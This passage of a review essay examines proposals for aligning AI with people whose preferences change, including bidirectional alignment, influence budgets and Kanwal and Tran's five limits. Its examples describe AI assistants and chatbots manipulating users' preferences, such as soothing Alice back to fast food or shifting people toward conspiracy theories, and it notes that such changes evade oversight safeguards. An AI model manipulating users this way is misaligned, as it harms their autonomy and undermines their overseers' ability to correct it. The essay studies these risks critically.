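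Kanwal and Tran give the most direct reply. They agree that the system's effect on preferences should be part of the model, but object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, which makes alignment trivial. They slightly overstate this by saying that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always passes the agreement test, but it fails the efficiency requirement whenever another policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none, as in Taylor's case. Their broader objection still holds, because real people's possible selves will rarely agree as fully as Taylor's do.

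Carroll and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion, writing that if every useful action is objectionable to some version of the person, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. But they remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change even without a theory of what is best for those friends. They therefore suggest aiming for trade-offs that people find acceptable instead of a single correct objective. Kanwal and Tran want a standard for judging changes in preference, and propose letting a system pursue a person's well-being only within limits on how it may change that person.

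## Proposals that accept human change and set limits on it

Proposals that let a system change people within limits belong to a wider line of research that treats human adaptation as part of alignment. Their supporters have to say which changes count as progress. If people meet that standard only because the system has already changed them, the alignment score can again improve because their preferences moved toward the system.

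### What people gain by adapting

Learning to use a tool well can mean agreeing with it more. Suppose a doctor starts using software to read scans and doesn't yet know when to trust it. After some months she learns that it rarely misses a fracture but often mistakes old scars for tumours, so she follows it on fractures and overrules it on scars. An agreement-based score would count her movement toward the software on fractures as better alignment, and her patients are better off for the change.

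People also adapt to shared conventions. Someone whose voice assistant understands "set a timer for six minutes" but not "tell me when the eggs are done" will change her wording without changing how she wants her eggs.

A more ambitious argument is that people would be better off without some of their preferences. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting those beliefs changes the preferences. They also cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and how much they speak up for themselves. An assistant that protected such preferences would help preserve the inequality. The philosopher John Dewey argued that people form their goals while acting and revise them as they see the results. If so, people may have no finished set of preferences to protect.

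But adaptation can also destroy what a person contributes. Suppose the doctor and the software are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 68% of the questions, and at least one of them is right on 96%, so a second look at the disagreements could catch most errors. If the doctor starts copying the software, they agree on every question, including the 20% they both get wrong. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, describes how repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the knowledge that made a person a useful partner.

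### Bidirectional alignment

In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), Shen, Knearem and colleagues set out the best-known programme of this kind. They reviewed 411 papers, most published between 2019 and early 2024, and concluded that researchers usually treat alignment as a static process in which only the AI system changes. They propose alignment in both directions instead. "Aligning AI to humans" means using what people specify to train, steer and customise AI. "Aligning humans to AI" means studying how people's thinking and behaviour adapt to AI, and helping them to understand it, criticise it, work with it and adjust to its advances.

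Shen and colleagues keep human values as the goal of alignment, although the phrase "aligning humans to AI" may suggest that people should adopt a machine's values. The human half of their programme includes courses in AI literacy, explanations of a system's output, audits for bias, and help with judging how far to trust a system. Someone who gets better at criticising an AI system may agree with it less, so this half can succeed without raising an agreement-based score.

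Their longer-term proposals are riskier. Because AI use also changes people's values, Shen and colleagues suggest forecasting how those values might develop and preparing AI systems to adapt in advance. Acting on such a forecast can make it come true. If an assistant predicts that a user will lose interest in cooking and stops suggesting recipes, she may well lose interest as a result, and the assistant will seem to have understood her.

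They also propose safeguards, including training for human supervisors, dashboards that flag unusual behaviour, and ways for people to override a system. These safeguards help when people can recognise that a system is doing something they don't want, so they help much less when the system has changed what people want.

The programme still lacks an agreed measure of success. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), the plan for a 2026 workshop, lists how to measure bidirectional alignment among its questions for participants. Evidence on mutual adaptation is also limited. Of the 50 works in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, seven involved adaptation by both the people and the AI system. In 12 only the people adapted, in eight only the AI system did, and in 23 neither did.

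### A navigation task with a simulated human

Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, made mutual adaptation an explicit goal of training. In their main experiment, an AI agent must cross an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles but sees only the three-by-three area around itself. A partner sees the whole map and guides the agent with short messages, such as a compass direction or a number. The pair gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, 5 for every collision and a small amount for every word. An attempt ends after 80 steps.

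The partner, which the paper calls the human, was a neural network. Li and Song programmed it to garble 5% of its words and gave it a 10% chance of updating how it communicated after a message or an instruction. They trained it and the AI agent on the same reward. Other parts of the system generated new message codes, compared the two networks' internal representations, and occasionally guided the partner.

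To stop either side from changing too much, Li and Song gave each a budget. The training penalty for exceeding it is

λ × max(0, D − τ),

where *D* measures how far a network's behaviour has moved from its original policy, τ is the budget, and λ is the price of going over it. The price rises for as long as the network is over budget. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

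The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% for a version in which only the AI agent adapted. But the comparison version also lacked the code generator, the comparison of representations and the guidance, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain of 15 percentage points came from letting the partner adapt. Li and Song also report that the rate of mutual adaptation rose from 27.2% to 89.6%, which is to be expected because the partner in the comparison version couldn't adapt.

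Li and Song also tested 15 variants, with changes such as a larger code or a different budget, and the results are hard to reconcile with their main one. Success ranged from 3% to 16%, far below even the 70.3% of the simpler version, and the paper doesn't explain why. Pairs with loose budgets succeeded in 16% of attempts and those with tight budgets in 6%. Li and Song take this as a sign that freedom to change helps coordination. But all 15 success rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests 32 attempts per variant, although the appendix describes 500. With 32 attempts, loose budgets would have produced five successes and tight ones two, far too few to show that the budget mattered.

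Li and Song acknowledge that they tested no people, that attempts of 80 steps provide no evidence about long-term change, and that setting limits on AI's influence over human thinking needs wider discussion. Applying their budget to people would also require a different mechanism. Developers can penalise a simulated partner for changing too much, but with a real person they could only restrict the AI system, using a prediction of how that person would respond.

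### A shared code or new ends

The reward stayed the same throughout this experiment, so the two networks could change how they communicated but not their objective. The results therefore concern coordination on a shared code.

The paper's alignment score doesn't reflect this distinction. It averages five measures, including how well each partner predicts the other and how closely their internal representations match. Both can improve when the human becomes more predictable or starts to represent the task as the AI does. This is harmless when the goal is fixed and shared. But if a recommender used the same score, making its users more predictable would raise its score, which was Russell's original worry.

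A budget on behaviour also mixes up the two kinds of change. Suppose a person wants a robot to turn left, and says "left" 90% of the time and "right" by mistake the other 10%. She and the robot then agree to swap the two words. The divergence between her new behaviour and her old behaviour is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76.

Now suppose the words keep their meanings but the robot persuades her to want to turn right. She says "right" 90% of the time, and the divergence is again 1.76. A change in what she wants therefore uses as much of the budget as a change in what her words mean.

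We could tell the two cases apart by giving her a different robot that uses the ordinary words. If she has changed only her code, she will go back to saying "left", but if she has changed her aim, she will keep asking to turn right.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) warns of "value collapse", in which people drift from a rich set of values toward thin objectives that are easy to optimise. For example, someone who buys a watch that counts steps may learn to describe her health in steps, then gradually come to care more about the number than about feeling well. The paper suggests that an assistant should ask what a user who wants to live healthily actually cares about, which may be energy and joy in movement more than any measurement.

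### Five limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran apply limits to preferences and beliefs themselves. In Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, which includes both satisfaction and objective aspects of a good life. It may do so only in ways that respect five limits. A useful test case is Alice's assistant, which soothed her worries about her health until she was happy to go back to fast food:

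| Limit | Requirement | Does Alice's assistant pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Total conflict between layers of preference, such as wants and values, stays below a tolerance | Yes |
| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction, judged by their final preferences, stays below a tolerance | Yes |
| Bounded influence | Divergence from a baseline stays below one cap in total and another at each step | No, if the caps are tight and she would otherwise have kept to her diet |
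| Epistemic integrity | Expected factual error doesn't grow in any belief that shapes preferences | Only if it soothes her without misleading her |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain a person's preferences are, the more the system preserves their options | Probably, once she has settled down |

At first, Alice wants a burger but values her health, so her preferences conflict. The assistant can reduce the conflict by helping her eat better or by making her care less about her health, and the coherence measure improves either way. Kanwal and Tran's own example is a person who works to support a family but whose job undermines that commitment. They would have this person revise the practical goal to fit the deeper commitment, but their formula doesn't require the revision to go in that direction.

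Reflective endorsement is the most exposed of the five proposals to this problem, because the system has already changed the person who judges the outcome. It uses the person's later standpoint, as does the final objective, under which a system would convert Bob to conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a longer period, but this helps only if the person has doubts at some point during that period.

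Epistemic integrity would stop the assistant from telling Alice that burgers are healthy, but the assistant could still truthfully point out, every time she worried, that one burger makes little difference. The chatbots restricted to accurate arguments still shifted people toward conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran also confine this limit to factual error, so it wouldn't apply if Alice came to value comfort more than health.

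The limit on lost options can weaken as the system's influence grows. It matters most when a person's preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict, as Alice's are at first. Once the assistant has made her contented and predictable, it can be more confident about what she wants and has less reason to keep her options open. Kanwal and Tran say that a system must not narrow a person's ability to revise their values while uncertainty is high, which would protect Alice early on if the assistant recognised its own uncertainty.

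The goal of well-being offers some protection too. If health counts toward a good life, Alice's satisfaction isn't enough to meet that goal. But nobody can observe her well-being directly, so the assistant has to estimate it from her behaviour and feedback, which it has already influenced.

### How an influence budget adds up

Stopping Alice's assistant therefore depends in large part on the cap on divergence. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and with a baseline policy. The sum of these distances must stay below a budget *B*, and each distance must stay below a second limit, δ.

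Suppose Alice rates the importance of healthy eating at 8 out of 10 and would go on doing so without the assistant. The following table compares three ways in which the assistant might change her rating over ten weeks:

| Change in Alice's rating | Total divergence | Largest divergence | Fastest change in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 7 at once and stays there | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls to 3 at once and returns to 8 after two weeks | 10 | 5 | 5 |
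| Falls by 0.2 every week and ends at 6 | 11 | 2 | 0.2 |

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the largest divergence. If δ is 1, the formula allows the sudden fall to 7 but not the slow drift to 6, although the drift is five times slower. To limit speed, it would have to cap how much the divergence grows from one step to the next.

The total has a different problem, because a lasting change uses up more of the budget every week. A 1-point shift adds up to 10 after ten weeks and 52 after a year. Any permanent change, however welcome, will eventually exceed any fixed budget.

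Comparing expected preferences can also hide large changes. If the assistant is equally likely to raise Alice's rating to 10 or lower it to 6, the expected rating is still 8 and the divergence is zero. Measuring the distance in each possible outcome and then averaging would avoid this.

The baseline matters even more than the formula. If the baseline is what would happen without the system, an assistant that helps a smoker quit uses up its budget, while one that leaves him smoking uses none. Kanwal and Tran accept that such a baseline is insufficient where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. For teaching, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which kinds of influence are normal before the budget can be used to identify excessive influence.

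Of the quantities in the five limits, researchers come closest to measuring average divergence, because a randomised trial can estimate it. The four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, for example, compared their effects on people's interest in AI companionship. But Kanwal and Tran don't propose a value for the budget, so nobody can say whether the difference the trial found is too large. They also leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict and later dissatisfaction, how much of either to tolerate, and how to estimate factual error. They present the framework as a starting point for research, and argue that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements.

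### What an informed person would endorse

A budget limits the amount of change, but a small change can be manipulative and a large change can be welcome. Other proposals offer tests for whether a change is legitimate, meaning that it counts as the person's own. One common test is what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as a partial solution, in which an AI system could aim for the preferences a person would have with accurate beliefs, or even after thinking more carefully about what they value.

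This improves on asking Alice whether she is satisfied. She could learn how her diet is likely to affect her, and that the assistant soothed her because soothing had earned higher ratings in training. If she then objected, her earlier satisfaction would count for little.

The main objection is that not every change in preferences can be judged by whether the person is better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that values can also change through drift, deliberate effort or a transforming experience, and that the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones. Edelman and colleagues add that a theory based only on preferences can't determine what "full information" includes. Someone has to decide which facts matter and how to order and word them, and those decisions can affect what the person ends up preferring.

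One reply is that a test can be useful without being complete. Patients never have full information, but doctors can tell them the main risks of an operation before asking for consent. Kanwal and Tran cite work in bioethics that distinguishes autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness, so consent already involves more than a list of facts. Users of an AI system could similarly be told what it was trained to achieve and how it has changed other users. This would expose changes that depend on users' ignorance, but not changes like Derek's.

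### How the change came about

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster gave a classic account of preference changes that go wrong because of how they happen. He discussed the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when a process that people neither choose nor notice makes them stop wanting what they can't have. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. The same preference can therefore be suspect or legitimate, depending on how a person came to have it.

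If a video feed stops offering long films and a user stops wanting them, a score based on current preferences will improve even though the feed has become poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who raised the same concern about people adapting to oppressive conditions. Using Nora Ammann's 2023 work on legitimate and illegitimate value change, they argue that a good assistant should let a person's values grow through acceptable forms of exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them. For example, someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better is changing her values on purpose.

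*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, turns a test of this kind into criteria for classifying conversations. It doesn't count a new moral view as distortion if the user reflected on the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feels the result is authentically their own. It also excludes cases where the AI helped someone express values they already held, or where a factual correction led naturally to a different view.

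The weak point is the feeling of authenticity, because successful manipulation can produce it too. Participants who wrote with opinionated assistants felt in control of their text even though the assistants shifted their opinions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* treats internalising values from AI as alarming in itself, yet people usually feel that a value they have internalised is their own. A strict requirement for reflection would instead rule out many good changes. Children pick up kindness from their parents long before they can reflect on it, and adults pick up tastes from friends without deciding to.

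A defender of process tests could rely less on feelings and more on facts that an outsider can check, such as whether the system disclosed what it was trying to do, whether the person heard other views, and whether they could easily stop using it. To test for adaptive preferences, researchers can also restore the missing options. If the user goes back to long films as soon as the feed offers them, her indifference probably depended on not having them. If she doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because an adapted preference can outlast the conditions that caused it.

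### Standards that do not rest on preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an AI system by the norms of its role, so a general-purpose assistant would be judged against the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that developers already do something similar, because paid annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than which one they personally want. On this view, a good assistant admits when it doesn't know what someone values and leaves hard choices to the person. It also respects other people's interests, so it may refuse to help a user harm others even when the user sincerely wants to.

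This changes the verdict on Alice's assistant, because a good assistant doesn't quietly undermine her request for help with healthy eating, even if doing so would please her later. But the role also needs a rule for when Alice may cancel her request, or the assistant would hold her to an old preference forever.

Critics can object that norms only move the disagreement, since someone has to write them, and a norm against manipulation is of little use without a way to recognise manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone affected should negotiate the norms, and that different systems can follow different ones. This makes the loophole harder to exploit, because an assistant can talk one user out of a wish in a single conversation but can't rewrite a public standard that way. But if most people rely on AI systems to form their views on what the standard should be, those systems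 could influence the standard itself.

Edelman and colleagues try to give such judgments more structure. They argue that a list of preferences records what people choose but not why, so it can't be used to distinguish moral progress from arbitrary change. Their alternative, "thick models of value", represents values together with the reasons that support them. A new value can then count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the listener, which explains when each should come first.

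They illustrate this with moral graph elicitation, a method developed by Oliver Klingefjord and others. Participants considered questions such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A language model interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might, on reflection, point to the value of talking to trusted people with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

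This is encouraging evidence that people who disagree can accept a shared procedure. It doesn't show that the winning values were wiser, and the interviewer was an AI system whose questions could have influenced the answers. Kanwal and Tran also object that full-stack alignment describes good outcomes but doesn't provide a way to train systems to produce them. Edelman and colleagues concede that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations, and point to moral graphs as an early example.

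Whether the change in Alice's preferences is an improvement depends on details that no rating contains. If she ate reasonably well but worried about every meal, learning to care less about her diet could correct a real mistake, and the same soothing words would be good advice, but not if her health was at risk. Edelman and colleagues describe telling genuine moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question.
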